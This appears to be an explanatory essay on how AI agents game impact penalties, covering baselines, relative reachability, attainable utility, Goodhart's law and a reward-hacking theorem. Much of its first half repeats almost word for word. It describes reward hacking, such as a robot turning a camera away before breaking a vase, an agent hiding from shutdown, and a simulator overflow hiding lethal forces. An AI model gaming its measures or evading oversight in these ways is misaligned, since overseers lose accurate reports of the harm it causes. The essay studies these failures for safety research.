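# How Impact Penalties Are Gamed: Lower Measured Change, Undiminished Harm

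## What an impact penalty measures and how it can be gamed

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2016 as a general remedy for side effects. The aim is for the agent to do its task and leave everything else roughly as it would have been. But designers can only measure change with a formula, and an agent under heavy optimisation may find behaviour that lowers the formula's result while the damage stays the same or grows.

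Side effects arise because a reward function always omits some things people want left alone. The usual example is a robot that must cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on arrival time, walking through the vase is the better policy, and training will tend to find it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Even if the designers correct the mistake at once, the equipment stays broken. They could have added a term for the equipment beforehand, and then terms for spilt paint and injured workers, but the list could go on indefinitely. An impact penalty is an attempt to limit side effects without such a list.

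### The penalised reward

Most work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in one step. The available actions usually include a no-op, or doing nothing for that step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total of discounted rewards.

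The penalty enters at each step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward that the agent then receives as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The next state is sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state that the formula compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the measured change between these two states as a single number, and β is the penalty per unit of measured change.

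The size of the penalty matters because some tasks require damage. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Suppose that either breakage registers as a change of 0.5, that the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 unit of reward, and that the omelette is worth 50. With any β between 2 and 100, the robot does what the designer wants. It walks round the vase, because the penalty for breaking it exceeds the reward for the shortcut, but it still breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette at any reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

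### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline compares it with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares it with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

A small example shows how they differ. A room contains an unbroken cup, an apple and an open window, and d counts the objects whose condition differs from the baseline. In the first step, the robot breaks the cup. In the second, it waits while a person eats the apple, as she would have done anyway. In the third, the robot closes the window.

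| Step | Event | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot breaks the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Person eats the apple | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Robot closes the window | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The robot did the same things in all three columns, but its penalty varies by a factor of three. The starting-state baseline penalizes it for the person's lunch. The inaction baseline does not, but it penalizes the robot for the cup at every step for as long as the cup stays broken. Only the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each of the robot's effects once, at the step in which the robot acts, and by construction it gives no penalty for waiting.

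### Two ways to measure deviation

Counting changed objects requires the kind of list that the penalty was meant to replace. Unreachability is a more general candidate, defined as 1 minus the ease with which the agent can return to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, the measure stays at its maximum of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, takes all states into account instead of one. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With a reachability discount of 0.9, a state one sure step away counts 0.9 and a state two steps away 0.81; without discounting, every state that the agent can be certain of reaching counts 1. The measure is the average loss of reachability over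 all N states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

A simple example is a world with four states: the robot is on the left or right of the room, and the vase is whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states, since it can always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two. Without discounting, the loss is 1 for each of the two unreachable states and 0 for the others, so the measured change is 2/4, or 0.5. A robot that walks around the vase can still reach all four states, so its penalty is 0. Discounting would add small penalties for reversible changes too, because a state counts slightly less when it takes one more step to reach.

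The maximum in the formula means that only losses count. The average gives every state equal weight. If we ignore the robot's position and put many vases in the room, each broken vase halves the number of states still reachable, so the penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The penalty grows with the damage, but the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth, so a robot that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states as a later refinement, perhaps with weights learnt from human feedback.

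Their experiments show the difference between the two measures in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares. A box blocks the way to the goal. The short path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it to where the agent can still move it. The unreachability penalty is the same for both, since either push makes the exact baseline state unattainable. Under every baseline, agents with that penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

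So did agents with a penalty on attainable utility, the approach of Turner and colleagues. They ask how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, the auxiliary rewards, and charge it for changes in that ability. Write Vₖ(s) for the best discounted total that the agent could collect from state s if auxiliary reward k were its only goal. With K auxiliary rewards, the deviation measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/K) · Σₖ |Vₖ(s′) − Vₖ(s)|

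If two auxiliary rewards have attainable values of 10 and 6 in the baseline state and 4 and 7 in the actual state, the measured change is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. If the formula uses one auxiliary reward for each state and counts only losses, it comes close to relative reachability.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that Turner and colleagues build on this idea, compares the chosen action a with the no-op ∅:

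R(s, a) − λ · Σₖ |Qₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, ∅)| / Σₖ Qₖ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and Qₖ(s, a) is the total that the agent could expect under auxiliary reward k if it took action a in state s and then pursued k as well as possible. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β. If the four numbers above are Q-values, with 10 and 6 for the no-op, the fraction is 7/16, and the default λ of 0.67 makes the penalty about 0.29.

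AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when people want to switch an agent off. An agent that hides from them is better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be when off, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards need little connection to anything people value. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their gridworlds. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. That may hold in small gridworlds, but these results don't show how far it extends beyond them.

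### Goodhart's law

Neither measure contains any notion of harm. Lost reachability and altered attainable utility are proxies for it, chosen because they can be computed without asking anyone what they value. Proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law originated in a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper and lists it as the first reference to the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later.

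Several different things can go wrong under that heading, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

- Regressional: whoever selects for a proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. Among policies with very low measured change, likewise, the errors will tend to run in the agent's favour.
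- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises them without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them.

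The side-effects problem is itself a Goodhart effect. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* labels it extremal, because the task reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is broken, so a policy can break it and still earn the maximum reward. The same post lists impact measures among the fixes, as a term that stands in for the preferences the reward omits. That term is a second proxy added to correct the first, and all four kinds of Goodhart failure can recur in it.

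### The test for gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. An agent that games an impact penalty does the same kind of thing, but exploits the penalty term instead of the task term.

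Let h be the real impact of a policy, meaning the harm or disruption that the designer wanted to prevent, whether or not d registers it. Given two policies, an optimiser games the penalty when it prefers the one with lower measured change d even though its real impact h is equal or higher. If the policies also differ in task reward, we can test whether the penalty causes this preference by setting β to zero, which removes the penalty. An optimiser that still prefers the same policy is only following the task reward.

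Researchers can apply the test in a gridworld because they know h there. Krakovna and colleagues score each agent with a performance function that represents the designer's true preferences and that the agent never observes. Turner and colleagues deduct 2 points whenever the side effect occurs, and the agent doesn't observe this deduction either. Outside gridworlds, people have to learn h by other means, and they often learn it late.

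Gaming a penalty is easy to confuse with the penalty being too weak. Suppose the robot in the room has three policies, and the formula computes d from a camera reading.

| Policy | r | d | h | r − 0.3·d | r − 2·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9.7 | 8 |
| Walk round the vase | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Turn the camera away, then walk through the vase | 9.5 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

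At β = 0.3 the robot walks through the vase in view of the camera. The measure registers the damage correctly, but the penalty is too small to prevent it. If the third policy did not exist, raising β to 2 would make the robot walk around the vase. With the third policy available, the larger penalty instead makes it worth a loss of half a unit for the robot to turn the camera away before breaking the vase. This reduces d from 1 to 0 but leaves h unchanged. Raising β further does not help, because the penalty is β times d and d is already zero.

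A very high penalty weight can prevent an agent from completing its task. In the AUP experiments, agents with a weight λ above 1 never finished an episode by reaching the goal.

### How much room a proxy leaves

The camera is an obvious weakness, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how much it would take for a measure to have none. The paper defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted totals under the two reward functions, this means the set contains policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher total under one never lowers the total under the other.

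Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe in their sense. Whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms strictly above another, the higher-ranked set has at least one more of the rewarded rooms, so the unrewarded kitchen can at most make the two sets equal in true value.

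The same arithmetic applies to damage. Suppose a house contains three vases, h counts every vase the robot breaks, and d counts only the first two. If the robot's policies are deterministic, a lower d never comes with a strictly higher h. The penalty can still be gamed, because a robot that breaks the third vase instead of the first lowers d from 1 to 0 while h stays at 1. This swap meets the test for gaming but not the definition of hackability, which requires a strict reversal.

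The strict reversal also occurs when the robot can act at random. A policy that breaks the first vase with probability one half has d = 0.5 and h = 0.5, while a policy that breaks the third vase for certain has d = 0 and h = 1. The second policy has less measured change but does twice the expected harm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this extends beyond the example. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected total reward. Their abstract mentions only the constant case.

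The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose that two reward functions are unhackable and that neither is constant. Some policy is then best under both, and some policy is worst under both. By choosing the best with probability p and the worst otherwise, the agent can produce every value in between. Suppose another policy π is worth as much as the mixture with p = 0.6 under the first reward function, but only as much as the mixture with p = 0.4 under the second. The mixture with p = 0.5 is then worse than π under the first and better under the second, which is a strict reversal. To avoid such reversals, every policy must match the same mixture under both reward functions, so the two rankings are identical.

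Agents that choose each action from the current state alone cannot carry out such a coin toss, so the proof for them is different. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. The total is therefore linear in those visit counts. On any set of policies that has volume in the space of policies, two linear functions avoid disagreement only if they increase in exactly the same direction.

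With an impact penalty, the proxy is r − β·d and the true reward is r − β·h. A constant objective would be useless, so the two are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every pair of policies the same way. By linearity, this requires that measured change d, summed over a run, differ from real impact h only by a constant, a change of scale and a multiple of the task reward. An average over reachable states or randomly drawn auxiliary rewards will meet this requirement only by luck. If a measure doesn't meet it, some change of policy raises the penalised reward while making the outcome worse by the designer's own standard. The theorem also applies to −d and −h alone, without the task reward. Unless one of them is constant or they rank policies identically, some policy has less measured change and more real impact than another.

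The proof assumes finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. An inaction baseline fits these assumptions only if the state also records the time and what would have happened without the agent. Adding this information only changes how the state is defined, so I expect few designers could use this requirement to avoid the proof's conclusion.

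## What an impact penalty measures and how it can be gamed

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Researchers have worked on such penalties since about 2016 as a general remedy for side effects, with the aim that the agent does its task and leaves everything else roughly as it would have been. But the penalty can only be based on a formula's measure of change, and an agent under heavy optimisation may find behaviour that lowers this measure while the damage stays the same or grows.

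Side effects arise because a reward function always omits some of the things people want left alone. The usual example is a robot that must cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on arrival time, walking through the vase is the better policy, and training will tend to find it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Even if the designers correct the mistake at once, the equipment stays broken. They could have added a term for the equipment beforehand, and then terms for spilt paint and injured workers, but the list would never be complete. An impact penalty is meant to make such a list unnecessary.

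### The penalised reward

Most work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the agent can do in one step, and the actions usually include a no-op, which means doing nothing. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each step the agent receives a numerical reward. Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total of discounted rewards.

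The penalty enters at each step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward that the agent then receives as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the next state, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure d gives the measured change between these two states as a single number, and β is the penalty per unit of measured change.

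An impact penalty allows irreversible change when the reward is large enough, which matters because some tasks require such change. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Suppose that either breakage registers as a change of 0.5, that the shortcut through the vase is worth 1 unit of reward, and that the omelette is worth 50. With any β between 2 and 100, the robot does what the designer wants: it walks round the vase, because the penalty for breaking it exceeds the reward from the shortcut, but it still breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette at any reward, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint.

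### Three baselines

An impact penalty compares the current world with a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

A small example shows how they differ. A room contains a whole cup, an apple and an open window, and d counts the objects whose condition differs from the baseline. In the first step, the robot breaks the cup. In the second, it waits while a person eats the apple, as she would have done anyway. In the third, the robot closes the window.

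| Step | Event | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot breaks the cup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Person eats the apple | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Robot closes the window | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The robot did the same things in all three columns, but its penalty varies by a factor of three. The starting-state baseline penalizes it for the person's apple. The inaction baseline does not, but it penalizes the robot for the cup at every step while the cup stays broken. Only the stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each of the robot's effects once, at the step in which the robot acts, and by construction it never penalizes waiting.

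### Two ways to measure deviation

Counting changed objects requires a list of which objects to count, and the penalty is meant to replace such a list. A more general measure is unreachability, which is 1 minus how easily the agent can return to the baseline state. But once the agent has done anything irreversible, unreachability is at its maximum of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred.

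Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, takes all states into account instead of one. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With a reachability discount of 0.9, a state one sure step away counts 0.9 and a state two steps away 0.81; without discounting, every state that the agent can be certain of reaching counts 1. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

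d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a world has four states: the robot is on the left or right of the room, and the vase is whole or broken. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four states, since it can break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only two. Without discounting, the loss is 1 for each of the two unreachable states and 0 for the others, so the measured change is the average, 2/4 or 0.5. A robot that walks around the vase can still reach all four states, so its penalty is 0. Discounting would add small penalties for reversible changes too, because a state counts slightly less when it takes one more step to reach.

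The average gives every state equal weight, so each additional broken vase adds less to the penalty than the one before. If we ignore the robot's position and the room holds many vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The penalty is then 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The tenth adds less than 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine has almost no reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps using human feedback to learn the weights, as a later refinement.

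Their experiments compare the measures in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the short path, it pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it afterwards. Either push makes the exact baseline state unattainable, so unreachability is at its maximum in both cases. Under every baseline, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

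So did agents with a penalty on attainable utility, the approach of Turner and colleagues. It rests on how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, the auxiliary rewards, and charges the agent for changes in that ability. Write Vₖ(s) for the best discounted total that the agent could collect from state s if auxiliary reward k were its only goal. With K auxiliary rewards, the deviation measure is

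d(s; s′) = (1/K) · Σₖ |Vₖ(s′) − Vₖ(s)|

If two auxiliary rewards have attainable values of 10 and 6 in the baseline state and 4 and 7 in the actual state, the measured change is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. A version that uses one auxiliary reward for each state and counts only losses is close to relative reachability.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the full penalty that Turner and colleagues build on this idea, compares the chosen action a with the no-op ∅:

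R(s, a) − λ · Σₖ |Qₖ(s, a) − Qₖ(s, ∅)| / Σₖ Qₖ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is now the task reward, and Qₖ(s, a) is the total the agent could expect under auxiliary reward k if it took action a and then pursued k as well as possible. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β. If the four numbers above are Q-values, with 10 and 6 for the no-op, the fraction is 7/16, and the default λ of 0.67 makes the penalty about 0.29.

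AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off is better able to pursue almost any goal than it would be when off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards need little connection to anything people value. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. They take this as support for the idea that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, though gridworlds are weak evidence for so broad a claim.

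### Goodhart's law

Neither measure contains any notion of harm. Lost reachability and altered attainable utility are attractive proxies for it because a computer can calculate them without asking anyone what they value. But proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which people now mostly quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper and lists it as the first reference to the law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later.

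Several different things can go wrong under that heading, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

- Regressional: whoever selects for a proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone. Among policies with very low measured change, likewise, the errors will tend to run in the agent's favour.
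- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises them without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may be legend, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them.

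The side-effects problem is itself a Goodhart effect. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* classifies it as extremal, because the task reward doesn't depend on the vase and a policy can therefore get the maximum reward while breaking it. The same post lists impact measures among the fixes, as a term that stands in for the preferences the reward omits. That term is a second proxy, so all four kinds of Goodhart failure can occur again in it.

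### The test for gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal statement of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. An agent that games an impact penalty does the same kind of thing, but exploits the penalty term instead of the task term.

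Let a policy's real impact h be the harm or disruption that the designer wanted to prevent, whether or not d measures it. Given two policies, an optimiser games the penalty when it selects the one with lower measured change d but equal or higher real impact h. If the policies also differ in task reward, setting β to zero tests whether the penalty caused the choice. An optimiser that makes the same choice without the penalty is only following the task reward.

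Researchers can apply the test in a gridworld because they know h there. Krakovna and colleagues score each agent with a performance function that represents the designer's true preferences and is hidden from the agent. Turner and colleagues deduct 2 points whenever the side effect occurs, and the agent doesn't see this deduction either. Outside such toy worlds, people have to learn h by other means, often late.

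A penalty that is being gamed is easy to confuse with one that is merely too weak. Suppose the robot in the room has three policies, and the formula computes d from a camera's reading.

| Policy | r | d | h | r − 0.3·d | r − 2·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9.7 | 8 |
| Walk round the vase | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Turn the camera away, then walk through the vase | 9.5 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

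At β = 0.3, the robot walks through the vase in view of the camera. The measure correctly includes the damage, but the penalty is too small to prevent it. If the camera were fixed, raising β to 2 would make the robot walk around the vase. If the camera can be moved, the robot instead turns it away and then breaks the vase, because avoiding the larger penalty is worth the half unit it loses by turning the camera. The measured change d falls from 1 to 0, but the harm h stays the same. Raising β further doesn't help, because the penalty remains zero when d is zero.

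A very high penalty weight can also stop an agent from completing its task. In the AUP experiments, agents with λ above 1 never finished an episode by reaching the goal.

### How much room a proxy leaves

The camera is an obvious weakness in the measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how demanding it would be to find a measure with no weaknesses. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. In symbols, if J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted totals under the two functions, the set contains policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher total under one can never lower the total under the other.

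Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe in their sense. Whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms strictly above another, the higher set includes at least one more of those two rooms, so counting the kitchen can at most make the two sets' true values equal.

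The same arithmetic applies to damage. Suppose a house contains three vases, h counts every vase the robot breaks, and d counts only breaks among the first two. If the robot's policies are deterministic, a policy with a lower d never has a higher h. The penalty can still be gamed, because a robot that breaks the third vase instead of the first lowers d from 1 to 0 while h stays at 1. This swap is gaming but doesn't meet the definition of hackability, which requires h to rise when d falls.

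If the robot may act at random, a strict reversal also becomes possible, in which the policy with less measured change does more expected harm. A policy that breaks the first vase with probability one half has measured change d = 0.5 and expected harm h = 0.5. A policy that breaks the third vase for certain has d = 0 and h = 1, so it has less measured change but does twice the expected harm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant (it gives every policy the same expected total) or both rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first condition.

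The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. By choosing the best with probability p and the worst otherwise, the agent can achieve any expected value in between. Suppose another policy π is worth as much as the mixture with p = 0.6 under one reward function, but as much as the mixture with p = 0.4 under the other. The mixture with p = 0.5 is then worse than π under the first and better under the second, a strict reversal that unhackability rules out. So π must match the same mixture under both reward functions. This holds for every policy, so the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

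Agents that choose each action from the current state alone cannot carry out such a coin toss, so the proof for them is different. A policy's expected total is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so it is linear in those visit counts. If two linear functions do not increase in exactly the same direction, then any set of policies that has volume in the space of policies contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders.

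With an impact penalty, the proxy reward is r − β·d and the true reward is r − β·h, where d is measured change and h is real impact. Leaving aside constant objectives, which would be useless, the two are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every pair of policies the same way. Because of linearity, this means that d, summed over a run, may differ from h only by a constant, a change of scale and a multiple of the task reward. An average over reachable states, or over randomly drawn auxiliary rewards, will meet that condition only by luck. With any measure that doesn't meet it, switching between some pair of policies raises the penalised reward but makes the outcome worse by the designer's own standards.

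The proof assumes finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. An inaction baseline fits this setting only if the state also records the time and what would have happened without the agent. Adding this information only changes how the state is described and does not obviously avoid the proof's conclusion.

Restricting the set of policies gives only limited help. Keeping only policies that do nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not change the result, because both sets still have volume. In a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every reward function has some unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that this holds only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line. So r − β·h is guaranteed a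 partner, but that partner may not be r − β·d for the d a designer has chosen.

The same 2026 paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inexact model of the world. For these agents, there is no general guarantee even when the set of policies is finite. Impact penalties rely on such models because the world in which the agent did nothing never occurs and has to be simulated. Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agents a perfect simulator.

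The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if a proxy and the true objective differ by at most ε on every policy in a finite set, then the policy that maximises the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε. This is because the proxy can score the truly best policy at most ε too low and its own top policy at most ε too high. For an impact penalty, if the totals of d and h never differ by more than δ, the loss is at most 2βδ. This guarantee requires the limit δ to hold for every policy. A designer who has checked d against h on ordinary behaviour knows the error only for that behaviour, and optimisation may select a policy that behaves differently.

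The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. But if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values, so optimizing the measure harder makes things worse.

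A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict, because a search may never find the pair of policies that makes the proxy hackable. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

Finding the weakness in an impact penalty requires examining each part of the measure, because a proof that a weakness exists does not locate it. The number d starts from a reading taken by a sensor, a simulator or a log, and an agent may be able to change the reading without changing the thing it measures. The formula then compares the reading with a baseline. A poor baseline can reward interference (stopping changes that other people or nature would have made) or offsetting (reversing one's own good result after collecting the reward for it). It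 also matters when the penalty is applied, because harm can arrive several steps after the action that caused it.

The designer of a penalty also has to decide whose acts count, since an agent might build a second machine and leave the work to it. The designer must then choose what to measure, and harm can shift to whatever the measure omits. The last choice is the distance function, which reduces two states (or two probability distributions, for KL divergence) to a single number. That number can be small even when the effect is very large.

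## False readings: a brake simulator, deleted files and the Volkswagen emissions test

An impact penalty fails most simply when it relies on a false reading. If the reading shows little change, the penalty is small however much the world has changed. The clearest examples come from outside research on impact penalties. They involve limits on mechanical stress, processor time, replication speed and exhaust gases. In each case, an optimiser lowered the number without lowering what the designer cared about.

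Several of the examples come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes (mutations), scores each copy with a fitness function and lets the high scorers produce more copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes that researchers told about their own experiments. The editors chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen, but it is useful for its detail about how each exploit worked.

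### An impossible force in a brake simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to evolve programs that brake landing aircraft. In his simulation, the aircraft hooks onto a cable, which pulls tape from two drums, and a computer slows the aircraft by applying pressure to the drums. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a program that runs once for every 10 metres of cable, receives readings such as the rotation speed of the drums, and returns the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. It has to handle aircraft that weigh 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second.

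If the program brakes too gently, the aircraft runs past the end of the system at 335 metres. If it brakes too hard, it can break the cable, damage the aircraft or injure the pilot. The margin is fairly narrow, because an aircraft at 100 metres per second needs an average deceleration of about 1.5 g to stop in 335 metres, and the limit for the pilot was 2.8 g. Feldt penalised each program for overrunning, for a cable force above 360 kilonewtons, for a deceleration above 2.8 g and for a hook force beyond what the aircraft's structure could bear. He added up the penalties over all the test landings, so a perfect program would score zero. The three penalties on force work like an impact penalty.

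Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected evolution to need many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and some kinds of number wrap around when they outgrow it, as an old car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator therefore sometimes computed an enormous force as zero. With no recorded force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, the program incurred no penalty and got a perfect score for a landing that would have killed everyone on board.

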